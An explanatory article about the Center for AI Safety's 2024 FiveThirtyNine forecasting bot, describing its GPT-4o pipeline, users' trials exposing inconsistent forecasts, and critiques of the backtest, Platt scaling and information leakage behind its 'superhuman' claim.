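# FiveThirtyNine: the Center for AI Safety's September 2024 forecasting bot and its "superhuman" claim

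## What the Center for AI Safety released in September 2024

FiveThirtyNine was a forecasting bot that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put online in September 2024. A visitor typed in a question about the future, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and within seconds the bot returned a probability with a written argument for it. It ran on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship language model. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, by Long Phan, Andrew Zeng, Mantas Mazeika, Adam Khoja and Dan Hendrycks (2024), called the bot superhuman, meaning that it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The evidence was a test on 177 questions that had already been settled.

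CAIS, directed by Hendrycks, is a US non-profit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. It publishes research, supports other people's research and lobbies for legislation, according to its year-end newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024).

### Crowds, markets and scores

Forecasters of this kind answer questions that have a definite answer and a deadline, and they give a probability instead of a yes or no. They are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

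Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%, which is no better than saying 50% every time. Brier scores are only comparable on the same questions, since a list full of near-certainties improves everyone's score.

The 177 questions came from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events and receive scores for accuracy, without betting money. In the FAS interview *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey likened Metaculus to infrastructure that lets thousands of people collaborate and pools what they know. A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts on the same question into one probability.

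Crowd forecasts are usually more accurate than most of the individuals in them, partly because of how averaging works. Suppose one person says 90%, another says 30%, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. The gain of 0.09 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. A simple average therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains more the more they disagree. It will not necessarily beat the best member, but in practice it often comes close. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander described Metaculus's combined estimates as more accurate than any individual contributor's.

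The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the word "superforecaster" for people with a record of forecasting far more accurately than most. Metaculus pays a selected group of forecasters, called Pros. Alexander describes them in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* as top professional superforecasters. They are harder to beat than the site's general crowd.

A prediction market instead derives a probability from the price at which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 on a "yes" trades at 60 cents, the price can be read as a 60% probability.

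The cleanest way to test an AI forecaster is a live test, in which testers ask it about things nobody knows yet and wait for the outcome, but this can take months or years. CAIS used a quicker method called retrodiction, or backtesting, in which testers ask about events that have already happened while trying to hide the outcome from the bot. The events must fall after the language model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it is supposed to have no training data (CAIS gave October 2023 for GPT-4o). If the bot can search for news, the search must also return only what a person could have read on the date of the forecast. Later information that gets through anyway is called leakage, and a bot that benefits from it is partly looking up the answer.

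### The parts of the release

CAIS dated its blog post 9 September 2024, though some copies are dated 8 September. In it, CAIS made the case for the bot to a general audience, describing what it did, how well it had scored and what such bots might be good for.

The demo was free and open to anyone. Users could click a gear icon to see the prompt, the written instructions that guided GPT-4o through each forecast. CAIS had not given the model any extra training in forecasting, so apart from the article search, the prompt was most of what distinguished FiveThirtyNine from GPT-4o itself.

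A four-page technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (LLMs are large language models), gave the method and results. Besides the report and a web form, CAIS published the code, which let outsiders, including critics, see how the bot filtered articles by date and run it on their own questions. Within a week, staff of FutureSearch, a company that builds its own forecasting bots, disputed the report in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*.

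The team also posted the announcement on discussion forums popular with AI safety researchers, under the title "AI forecasting bots incoming". The forum version is slightly milder, with "an AI forecasting bot" in place of the "superhuman AI forecasting bot" on CAIS's own page, but it makes much the same comparison with crowds.

Hendrycks made the boldest claims in a post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *AI prediction markets* (2024) reproduced. He presented "an AI that can predict the future at a superhuman level" and explained in parentheses that this meant on par with groups of human forecasters working together. He concluded from this that "AI forecasters will soon automate most prediction markets".

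Alexander thought FiveThirtyNine had the same basic structure as earlier forecasting AIs such as FutureSearch's, which fetch relevant news and then prompt a language model to reason like a superforecaster. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it was the first high-quality AI forecaster he knew of that the public could use for free, and he credited the team for this because such systems tend to be expensive to run.

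### Nate Silver's remark and the bot's name

Phan and colleagues opened their announcement with the election forecaster Nate Silver. They wrote that Silver, when asked how long AIs would need to reach superhuman forecasting abilities, had answered "15 or 20" years. FiveThirtyNine was their reply, and *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, a post about measuring bots against people, also describes the release as CAIS's response to Silver's skepticism.

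The quotation is accurate, but Silver was answering a slightly different question. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), recorded on 22 July 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen first asked Silver when an AI could interview him for half an hour and then forecast the next presidential election better than he would. Silver called election forecasting "an oddly hard problem", with sparse data and many judgment calls, and added that he had become less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable. Cowen then said "Maybe it's not super" and asked instead about an AI as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Cowen guessed three to four years, perhaps two. Silver said he expected it to take longer and, when pressed for a number, gave 15 or 20 years.

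The standard under discussion was a single superforecaster, and the word "superhuman" came from CAIS. The paraphrase makes Silver's forecast look less bold than it was, because fifteen years is a long time to wait for a machine that matches one superforecaster but a fairly ordinary guess for one that surpasses all of humanity. Silver reasoned that prediction is a hard skill that probably benefits from life experience, and that loosely structured problems are difficult for both people and AIs.

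The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives Silver's prediction as 10 to 15 years and contrasts it with Cowen's guess of one to two years. Both figures come from the pair's next conversation, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025). Cowen recalled Silver's earlier prediction there as "at least 10 to 15 years", and Silver said that was probably about right. His original prediction was 15 or 20 years, so that is the figure to compare with the 2024 release.

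Conversations with Tyler (2024) released the first episode on 21 August, and CAIS's announcement is dated only nineteen days later. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the team built the bot in that time. The remark gave the team an opening paragraph for the announcement and probably a name for the bot.

Silver founded the website FiveThirtyEight, whose name refers to the 538 electors who formally choose the US president. Phan and colleagues never explain why they chose a name one number higher, but it is evidently a joke at Silver's expense, and Alexander acknowledged it with a "ha ha". The joke was slightly out of date, because Silver had told Cowen that he had been formally away from the site for "a year and change". He said he had started it "on a lark", after he lost his living to a US crackdown on payments to online poker sites. It had belonged to Disney, first under ESPN and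 then under ABC News. In the summer of 2024 Silver was writing a newsletter and consulting for Polymarket, a prediction market and one of the businesses that Hendrycks expected bots to automate.

### What CAIS wanted forecasting bots for

Phan and colleagues argued that an AI that gave well-founded probabilities could help with two problems by acting as a "neutral intelligent third party". The first is that leaders of governments and companies struggle to make good decisions on complicated subjects, because they cannot absorb all the relevant information or tell which sources to trust. The second is that online arguments about uncertain matters tend to end in name-calling. The team hoped the bot would have effects like those of Wikipedia or Community Notes, the feature that lets X users add context to misleading posts. They also saw a link to the Center's concern with catastrophic risk, since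 better foresight might make people more prudent in handling increasingly powerful AI systems.

They suggested building such a bot into chatbots and personal assistants, where it could give policymakers impartial estimates and put numbers on dangers that experts can foresee but the public cannot yet. Their example was that China might steal OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also suggested showing probabilities beside news stories and social media posts that make claims about the future. A news story on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, would show the chance that the governor would sign it.

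That last example is a little at odds with describing the bot as a neutral third party. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, had co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the center's year-end newsletter. The bill passed the legislature but was vetoed. There is no sign that anyone biased the bot's answers on the subject. But a published probability can influence the event it describes, and the owner of a widely used forecaster would sometimes have a stake in the outcome. Phan and colleagues listed self-fulfilling prophecies among the hazards of forecasting, along with automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's output) and the neglect of tail risks (unlikely but extreme events). Neglecting tail risks is a particular problem for a tool meant to help people anticipate severe dangers.

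The economic argument for bots was that human forecasting is often slow and expensive. Researchers often make this complaint, and *ForecastBench* (2024), a paper introducing a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives it as a reason to automate forecasting. Phan and colleagues wrote that bots are several orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than prediction markets, and that they need no cash prizes to keep their forecasts up to date. If bots really are as accurate as the markets, Hendrycks's prediction about automating the markets follows fairly naturally.

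The case for using a bot is strongest for distant events. In the 2024 podcast, Cowen said the existing markets did not change his mind about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a question CAIS later used to demonstrate the bot. Silver's explanation was that few traders want to tie up money for so long. A bot doesn't have that problem, but nobody can check its forecast for 2030 until then, so users would have to rely on its record elsewhere for the questions where it has the least competition.

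Markets have an advantage over even a fast, cheap bot when news has not yet been published, because they pay people to find things out. Some traders trust a price because they assume other traders must know something, and Silver pointed out to Cowen that this works only if somebody is contributing real information. FiveThirtyNine drew on its training data and on articles, and Phan and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss anything found in neither. A bot of this design could replace much of the work of weighing public evidence, but people with private knowledge would still need a reason to reveal it.

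CAIS promised to keep the demo available "for now" and hoped that AI companies would quickly build similar forecasting into frontier models, the most capable systems on the market. The demo was online when The Decoder covered the release in *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*. In its year-end newsletter, CAIS named six research projects as highlights of 2024, but FiveThirtyNine was not one of them.

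## How the demo made a forecast, and what users found when they tried it

### One question from start to finish

Phan and colleagues illustrated the bot with the question "Will Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?", to which it answered 52%. To produce the forecast, GPT-4o first wrote search queries, which the surrounding software ran to collect articles. GPT-4o then received the articles, the question and a long prompt, and wrote a report that ended with a probability.

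The demo prompted GPT-4o to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting". Such instructions are common. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the economist Janna Lu also told every model she tested that it was a superforecaster. The hope is that a language model trained on both good and bad forecasting will imitate the good.

The bot ran searches for news and opinion pieces that might bear on the election. It needed recent articles for the Trump question because GPT-4o's training data ended about nine months before Joe Biden withdrew from the race. Without them, the model answered as if Biden were still running.

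GPT-4o then summarized the key facts, using the articles and information from its training. It listed reasons Trump might or might not win and weighed each by its strength and salience. The Decoder reproduced a chart of these arguments from CAIS's example.

After that, GPT-4o combined the arguments into a tentative probability, correcting for negativity and sensationalism in the news. Newspapers run many more stories about wars that might start than about wars that probably won't, so a model that took its articles at face value would overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The next step in the prompt was a sanity check, in which GPT-4o reasoned further and could raise or lower the number before giving the final 52%.

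The bot did all of this weighing in prose. A language model writes a little at a time and takes everything it has written so far as input, so the arguments it lists before giving a number can influence that number. But the number doesn't have to follow from the arguments, whereas it would if a formula calculated it from their weights.

Alexander described the bot in Astral Codex Ten as a "heavily-modified copy of ChatGPT". This is misleading, because CAIS did not fine-tune GPT-4o (train it further) on examples of forecasting. Phan and colleagues listed the lack of fine-tuning as one of the bot's limitations and thought fine-tuning could make it far more accurate.

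Trump won, so the 52% forecast has a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. A forecast this close to even would have looked respectable whoever won, so it is very little evidence of how good the method was.

### What worked

Some early users were impressed. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the forum version of the announcement, called the bot's output "frighteningly competent", and another reported that a few first experiments had gone well. In *AI #81*, the newsletter writer Zvi (2024) credited "a rather simple prompt" with producing "a remarkably not-bad superforecaster" for some kinds of medium-term event. He was almost certainly referring to CAIS's prompt, released a few days earlier.

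A computational physicist ran the most thorough trials and was mostly critical, but recorded some successes. Asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the bot pointed out that she was dead and answered 0%. When the physicist reworded several questions to ask the opposite, the two probabilities added up to 100%, give or take about five points. The bot also gave a 2% chance that an asteroid 5 km across would hit the Earth in the next million years. Such impacts happen about once in 20 million years, which implies roughly 5%, so this was a decent answer to a question few people could answer offhand.

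Users could run these trials because the demo was free and open to the public, which Alexander had praised the team for. A reader of the physicist's results thanked CAIS for putting up a website that let anyone check its work easily.

### Deadlines, sizes and small chances

One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, and the bot gave a 35% chance. It gave 30% for 2040 and 2050. The later forecasts should have been at least as high as the first, because a weapon built in 2029 would count for all three deadlines. Another reader wondered whether tighter regulation or scarcer nuclear material in the 2030s might justify the drop. A third replied that it couldn't, because the question was about "before 2040", not "during 2040".

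The physicist extended the series to the end of the century in ten-year steps, and the probabilities sometimes stayed flat and sometimes fell. The series began with a 25% chance that Iran already had a weapon. Taken literally, that mistaken estimate of the present accounted for most of the bot's forecast for 2030. Rewording the question to ask whether Iran would "ever" have possessed a weapon made little difference.

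The bot also failed to adjust its forecasts for the size of the number in a question. Alexander asked whether Próspera, a privately governed settlement in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027. The bot said 35%, which he thought reasonable, but it gave the same probability for 100,000 residents in 2028. It cited plenty of interesting articles about Próspera's prospects but didn't work out how many people lived there or how fast the population was growing. FutureSearch's bot also skipped this step when he asked it the first question.

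The physicist found the same gap in a forecast about electricity. The bot gave nuclear power a 15% chance of being the largest source of US electricity in 2028, and commercial fusion, which did not exist, a 5% chance. Its probabilities for the competing sources did not add up to 100%. The physicist then used a different prompt to ask ChatGPT to estimate current nuclear output, likely additions, planned retirements and total generation before giving a probability. ChatGPT gave nuclear power a 2% chance, which the physicist still considered too high because reactors take about seven years to build and no new plants were planned.

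CAIS's description of the pipeline suggests why this happened. It includes a step for listing arguments on each side, but none for finding the current figure and working out how far it would have to move. An article about enthusiasm for nuclear power counts as an argument for "yes" whether the figure has to move by 1% or 50%.

The bot did particularly badly on very unlikely events. The physicist asked about the men's 100-metre record, which Usain Bolt has held at 9.58 seconds since 2009. The bot gave a 15% chance that somebody would beat it by 2030, which was at least plausible. But it gave a time under 7 seconds about ten times the probability of one under 8. It also gave a 1 in 100,000 chance to a time under 0.1 seconds, which would require running at about three times the speed of sound.

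A forecaster can make errors like these and still have a good Brier score. Forecasting 5% for something practically impossible adds a penalty of only 0.0025 on that question. Forecasting 0.1% instead would remove almost all of that penalty, but the difference would be too small to notice in the average score. Yet the first probability is fifty times the second, which matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

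The bot made a different kind of mistake on a basketball question. A commenter asked whether two teams from California would reach the 2025 NBA finals, and the bot gave a 15% probability. The right answer was essentially zero, because all of California's teams play in the Western Conference and only one team from each conference reaches the finals. The bot's report covered the Lakers' and Warriors' injuries, coaching and leadership, and noted the strength of the other Western Conference teams, but the forecast didn't account for both teams being in the same conference.

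### Old news and unstable answers

Alexander followed up a trial he had seen on Twitter by asking the bot for the probability that Biden would still be president in October 2025. The bot discussed Biden's age and mental condition and gave 55%, although Biden had left the race in July 2024 and his term was due to end in January 2025. Alexander at first thought GPT-4o's knowledge was out of date, but when he changed the year to 2029, the bot mentioned that Biden had dropped out in favour of Kamala Harris. He came to suspect that the similar wording had led the model to answer a more familiar question, whether Biden was too old to remain president. Either explanation could be right, since each run may have retrieved different articles.

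Another failure is easier to attribute to old information. After the Democratic Party had nominated Harris, the physicist asked whether she would be the nominee. The search found articles that made the nomination clear, along with older ones that treated it as uncertain, and the bot gave a probability of 75%. The model may have averaged the current articles with the outdated ones.

The bot could also give different answers to the same question. Five runs of the Iran question for 2030 produced 30%, 30%, 33%, 30% and 30%, but five runs for 2090 produced 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%. This variation probably accounts for some of the odd dips between decades. It explains the Próspera answers less well, because those two should have been very far apart. Phrasing also affected the forecasts. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* tried several wordings of basically the same question about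 self-improving AI and got answers from 10% to 78%.

Averaging several runs is an easy way to reduce random variation between answers. Lu asked each model for five predictions per question and combined them. A visitor who asked FiveThirtyNine only once could not tell whether the answer was typical.

### Whether the articles and the prompt mattered

If FiveThirtyNine was better than GPT-4o alone, the improvement had to come from the articles or the prompt. The physicist tried to separate their effects by pasting CAIS's prompt into ChatGPT without any articles, and then by replacing the prompt with a plain request.

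| What the model was given | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | China lands on the moon before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| The full demo, with prompt and articles | 18% | 85% |
| CAIS's prompt, no articles | 20% | 70% |
| A plain request for an analysis and an estimate | 35% | 85% |
| A plain request for a number only | 30% | 80% |

The articles moved the Taiwan forecast by two points and the moon forecast by fifteen. The prompt seems to have lowered the Taiwan forecast, but on the moon question the full demo and a one-line request gave the same answer. Single trials like these are weak evidence because the bot's forecasts could vary so much between runs. Both questions are also about distant events, and last month's news is of limited use in forecasting those. Retrieval is far more useful for a question like Trump's chances, where the model needed the news to identify his opponent.

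*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared eighteen elaborate prompts with a simple control on 100 questions, using five models, including GPT-4o. One of the prompts had a structure like that of CAIS's and made the model reflect on "yes" and "no" in several steps. Its Brier score was 0.004 worse than the control's, a difference indistinguishable from chance. In the main analysis, only one prompt had a statistically significant effect, and it made the forecasts worse. The study did not test CAIS's own wording, but it gives little reason to expect that a well-written prompt could make an ordinary model as accurate as a crowd of forecasters.

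The search may have helped more. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that in a fall 2025 tournament for bots, those that used more research sources tended to have higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.42. The five best bots with scaffolding (the search tools and instructions built around a model) beat their baselines without it by 5 to 11 points per question on the tournament's scale. By then nearly all the bot makers surveyed were using frontier models, and the review found that the choice of model mattered most. CAIS's general approach of giving a model research to work from was sound, even if its 2024 version added less than the team believed.

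### Ten questions that were about to settle

On 16 September 2024 the physicist put ten questions to the bot and recorded the crowd forecasts for the same events. Five questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and five from Metaculus. Most had only about two weeks left to run. All have since settled, so both the bot and the crowds can be scored.

| Question | Bot | Crowd | Outcome | Bot's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
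|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches 100 | 35% | 95% | Yes | 0.423 | 0.003 |
| The Fed cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | 15% | 52% | Yes | 0.723 | 0.230 |
| Biden is impeached in his first term | 7% | 1.4% | No | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Manchester City top the Premier League on 1 October | 85% | 82% | No | 0.723 | 0.672 |
| Vance and Walz shake hands at their debate | 65% | 83% | Yes | 0.123 | 0.029 |
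| The dollar reaches 0.935 euros before October | 65% | 1% | No | 0.423 | 0.000 |
| US health secretary declares an mpox emergency before October | 20% | 5% | No | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| Armed conflict involving China kills soldiers before October | 30% | 1% | No | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| California enacts SB 1047 before October | 75% | 50% | No | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| Russia completely bans YouTube before October | 60% | 2% | No | 0.360 | 0.000 |
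| **Average** | | | | **0.35** | **0.12** |

The bot would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The crowd was closer to the truth on all ten, though only barely on the question about Manchester City, where both scored badly because the team ended the month behind Liverpool.

The bot's errors are clearest in the rows where nothing happened. The dollar was worth about 0.90 euros and would have had to rise nearly 4% in two weeks, but the bot gave this a 65% chance. It gave a complete YouTube ban in Russia a 60% chance. Forecasters on Metaculus could see that little time was left and that things usually stay as they are. When asking about Carter, the physicist even told the bot the date and that the former president was alive. Carter had to survive only two more weeks, but the bot put his chances at 35%.

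These results are weak evidence of the bot's general accuracy, because a critic chose the questions and there were only ten. If the Fed had made a smaller cut and Manchester City had stayed on top, the bot would have scored 0.21 and the crowd 0.06. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random error in its probabilities still beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

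Lu's own results suggest that this sample made GPT-4o look worse than it was. Given summaries of news articles, the model scored about 0.19 on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024. She used a different prompt, news service and set of questions, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Still, 0.19 is probably a better guide than 0.35 to how well GPT-4o could forecast from the news that summer.

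### The faults CAIS had disclosed

Phan and colleagues had warned users that the bot "does poorly" on recent events and on questions about to settle, which covers the Harris forecast and most of the ten questions above. They had not tested it on financial markets, which was a second reason to doubt the dollar forecast. They also said that it had no way to reject an invalid question. When the physicist asked whether Australia's president would be re-elected, the bot said 70%, although Australia has no president.

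They also acknowledged that the probabilities were "not always completely consistent", and added that the same was true of prediction markets. The comparison is too favorable to the bot, because traders correct inconsistent market prices, while FiveThirtyNine produced each forecast separately and had no such correction. Suppose a market priced an Iranian nuclear weapon before 2030 at 35 cents and one before 2040 at 30 cents. A trader could sell the first contract, buy the second and keep at least 5 cents whatever happened, because any event that made the first contract pay would also make the second pay. Such trades would push the prices back into order.

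The rest of the list covered questions about users' personal lives, which CAIS had not designed the bot to answer, and information that appeared only on X. The list did not mention the bot's trouble with very small probabilities or its habit of collecting arguments without checking the numbers. Próspera's population, the sprint record and the future of nuclear power were all valid subjects, with plenty of public information and years left before their outcomes would be known, so a user who had read CAIS's warnings would have had no particular reason to distrust the bot's answers.

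## What "superhuman" meant, and the test behind it

Phan and colleagues inferred that FiveThirtyNine was superhuman from two premises:

1. The bot forecasts about as accurately as crowds of experienced forecasters.
2. Crowds are "for the most part superhuman".

The conclusion follows if "superhuman" means "more accurate than almost any individual" throughout the argument. The premise about crowds is then fairly safe, because averaging removes much of the error in individual forecasts. The claim that the bot matched a crowd needed empirical evidence, and the team offered its test on 177 Metaculus questions.

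Some crowds forecast much better than others, though, so a bot can match a general crowd and still do worse than a good team of people. FutureSearch cited figures from Tetlock's forecasting organization in which the combined forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.146, against 0.195 for all participants. Lu found that newer models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd but were still significantly worse than a group of experts.

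### The wording of the claim

The team worded the conclusion differently from place to place. On CAIS's website they reasoned that since crowds are superhuman, "so is FiveThirtyNine". On the forums they called the bot superhuman only "in a similar sense", and said that a discussion of its limitations would follow. In his post on X, Hendrycks claimed a "superhuman level" and put the comparison with groups of forecasters in parentheses. The title of the technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, extended the claim from one bot to language models in general.

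The forum wording is the most careful, because "in a similar sense" signals that "superhuman" has a special meaning. The X post had more than half a million views within two days, according to FutureSearch, and anyone who skipped the parentheses would have read a much bigger claim.

In both versions of the announcement, Phan and colleagues explained that by "superhuman" they meant "around crowd level in accuracy", not superhuman in every respect. They compared the bot to image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a photograph. Academics can call these programs superhuman at ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, even though the programs still misidentify adversarial images, which are pictures designed or selected to fool them. The team also conceded that the bot was "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways".

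The comparison supports a narrow claim, such as "superhuman on Metaculus questions", better than a claim about predicting the future in general. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can do well on ImageNet without having good vision in general, and argues that forecasting tests may be even less informative. Training on ImageNet produces visual skills that carry over to other tasks, but there is little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks carries over. Users also found many of the bot's known mistakes with ordinary questions, not adversarial ones in the usual sense.

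*Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* proposed a stricter standard. FutureSearch's staff would call an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently beat the crowd forecast on a large enough number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. A forecaster that matched the crowd would be "human-level". By this definition, CAIS's result would make FiveThirtyNine human-level even if the test had no flaws.

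One commenter suggested that this bar was unfairly high because the crowd forecast is itself routinely superhuman. FutureSearch's staff agreed that it was high, but replied that a few individuals perform at roughly the crowd's level, so a much lower bar would make some humans superhuman. Another commenter noted that Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it combines them. Part of the crowd's lead over individuals may therefore come from being up to date, and matching that is less impressive for a bot that has just read the news.

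Either definition is workable as long as readers know which one is in use. The two sides also partly agreed. FutureSearch accepted that bots could already be better than average or even experienced human forecasters, which is half of what CAIS claimed, but thought it very unlikely that any bot was close to the crowd or to a forecaster in Metaculus's top 2%. FutureSearch's staff disclosed a commercial interest in the question, since much of the company's work would be obsolete if a simple prompt could produce superhuman forecasts.

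### The 177 questions

Phan and colleagues tested the bot on past events whose outcomes were already known. They assumed GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was October 2023 and limited the article search by date. They reported 87.7% ± 1.4 accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

They disclosed little about how they chose the questions. The physicist who tried out the demo learned from comments on a Manifold market about the paper that the threshold was apparently 20 forecasters per question, and doubted that this was enough to produce the wisdom of crowds. Twenty may be enough, since averaging 20 forecasts with independent errors would shrink the typical random error to less than a quarter of its original size. The physicist also raised a bigger worry, that some of those people may have stopped updating their forecasts.

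The technical report said that the team sampled five forecasts per question and averaged "all metrics" across them. The first version of FutureSearch's critique misread this to mean that CAIS had compared the bot with five random Metaculus users instead of the crowd, which would have made the test much easier. A commenter pointed out that the five forecasts almost certainly came from the language model, and FutureSearch withdrew the claim on 12 September 2024. If the team scored each forecast separately and then averaged the scores, the bot did not get the benefit of averaging that the crowd had.

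Phan and colleagues did not define "accuracy" in their post. Paleka and colleagues describe the usual definition, which counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. The numbers fit this definition, since 154 correct answers out of 177 is 87.0%, and 776 correct out of the 885 forecasts in five runs is 87.7%. A forum commenter guessed that accuracy meant the average probability given to whatever actually happened. This fits less well, because the crowd's Brier score in the test was 0.0952, and a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time) with that score would give the actual outcomes an average probability of about 81%.

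Accuracy in the usual sense ignores confidence. If an event happens, a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast both count as correct. A forecaster who answers "no" to everything gets an accuracy equal to the share of questions that resolved "no", which the team did not report in the post. Paleka and colleagues recommend using accuracy only as a sanity check, because it does not reward forecasters for reporting their honest probabilities.

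The team did not define "± 1.4" either. The standard error of a score of 87.7% on 177 questions is √(0.877 × 0.123 / 177), or about 2.5 percentage points, so ± 1.4 is too small to be the ordinary sampling error. It may be the variation among the five runs. Repeating the questions reduces the noise from variation in GPT-4o's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 177 questions. The gap of 0.7 percentage points between the bot and the crowd is about 1.2 questions.

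Because the bot and the crowd answered the same questions, the uncertainty in the gap depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If there were ten such questions, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, well above the 0.7-point gap.

CAIS mostly claimed a tie, so the tiny gap was not a problem in itself. But a test this small cannot establish a tie very firmly, because a bot a few points worse than the crowd could have tied it by luck. An earlier, smaller study had the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) reported that a group of language models scored 0.20 on 31 questions and a human crowd scored 0.19, with no statistically significant difference. FutureSearch pointed out that the study counted forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. By that standard, the human crowd was no better than someone who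 answered 50% every time.

### Platt scaling

The technical report also gave Brier scores, which do take confidence into account.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 177 questions |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, before Platt scaling | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

The bot beat the crowd on this measure only after the team had applied Platt scaling, a formula that corrects finished forecasts for systematic over- or underconfidence. In its general form, it turns a forecast *p* into a new forecast *p′*:

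*p′* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*))

The logarithm converts the probability to a scale on which 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far away. The constant *a* stretches or shrinks the forecast on that scale, and *b* shifts it up or down. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the forecast stays the same. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, 90% becomes 96%, and 50% stays where it is. That would help a forecaster who usually leans the right way but is too cautious. A value of *a* below 1 makes an overconfident forecaster's predictions less extreme.

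Testers estimate *a* and *b* from questions whose outcomes they know. These questions should not be in the test, because constants fitted to the test questions carry information about the answers.

Platt scaling is a legitimate part of a forecasting bot. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses statistical calibration to counter biases in language models and applies Platt scaling as its last stage. Metaculus also found that Platt scaling improved the scores of bots in its live tournaments.

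However, CAIS used Platt scaling to correct the bot's forecasts and did not correct the crowd's. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggested asking whether the bot would still win if the human forecasts got the same treatment. The correction might well have helped them, since averaging people's forecasts pulls the result toward the middle and can leave it underconfident. Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065, and the crowd's score needed to improve by only 0.0018 to match the bot's.

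This matters less for the claim that the bot roughly matched the crowd. Before the correction, the bot was 0.0047 behind the crowd, and Danny Halawi and colleagues treated 0.02 as a large margin in an earlier paper on AI forecasting. If the rest of the test was sound, FiveThirtyNine was close to the crowd with or without Platt scaling.

### How the answers could have leaked

The more serious criticism was that the bot might have had information from after the forecast date, some of which could have come from GPT-4o's training. In a thread on X, Halawi pointed out that the model knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which was also the subject of a Metaculus question. Johnson became speaker on 25 October 2023, so this is compatible with a training cutoff at the very end of October. Astral Codex Ten reported better evidence from other users,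 who found that GPT-4o seemed aware of an earthquake in November.

Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Biden had met the Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023, and it responded that it had no information about a specific meeting. When they told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They noted that the press had already discussed a possible visit in October, so the answer could have been a guess.

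A few extra weeks of knowledge would help mainly with questions that settled in those weeks. They would help little with CAIS's example, whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. The bot could have learned the answer to such a question only through its article search.

One forum reader tested this by searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with the results limited to dates before October 2023. In this search, the first the reader tried, the top result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from 19 April 2024. Websites often update old articles without changing the publication date. Phan and colleagues also wrote that the attack did not occur, but news organizations reported an Israeli strike near Isfahan on 19 April. The original Metaculus question presumably set a stricter condition than CAIS's summary of it.

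One of the report's authors replied that the team had been more careful than the critics assumed. The forum reader then went through CAIS's code and confirmed that it checked for tags recording when a page was last updated, in addition to using the search engine's date filter.

The check could still miss pages with absent or incorrect tags, and old articles with new material in a sidebar or comment section. Paleka and colleagues describe a less obvious problem: removing updated articles can itself help the bot. Suppose an article argued in March that an attack was very likely, and an update in May reported that none had happened. The March version would have misled a person forecasting at the time, but the filter removes the whole page, so the bot never encounters the misleading argument.

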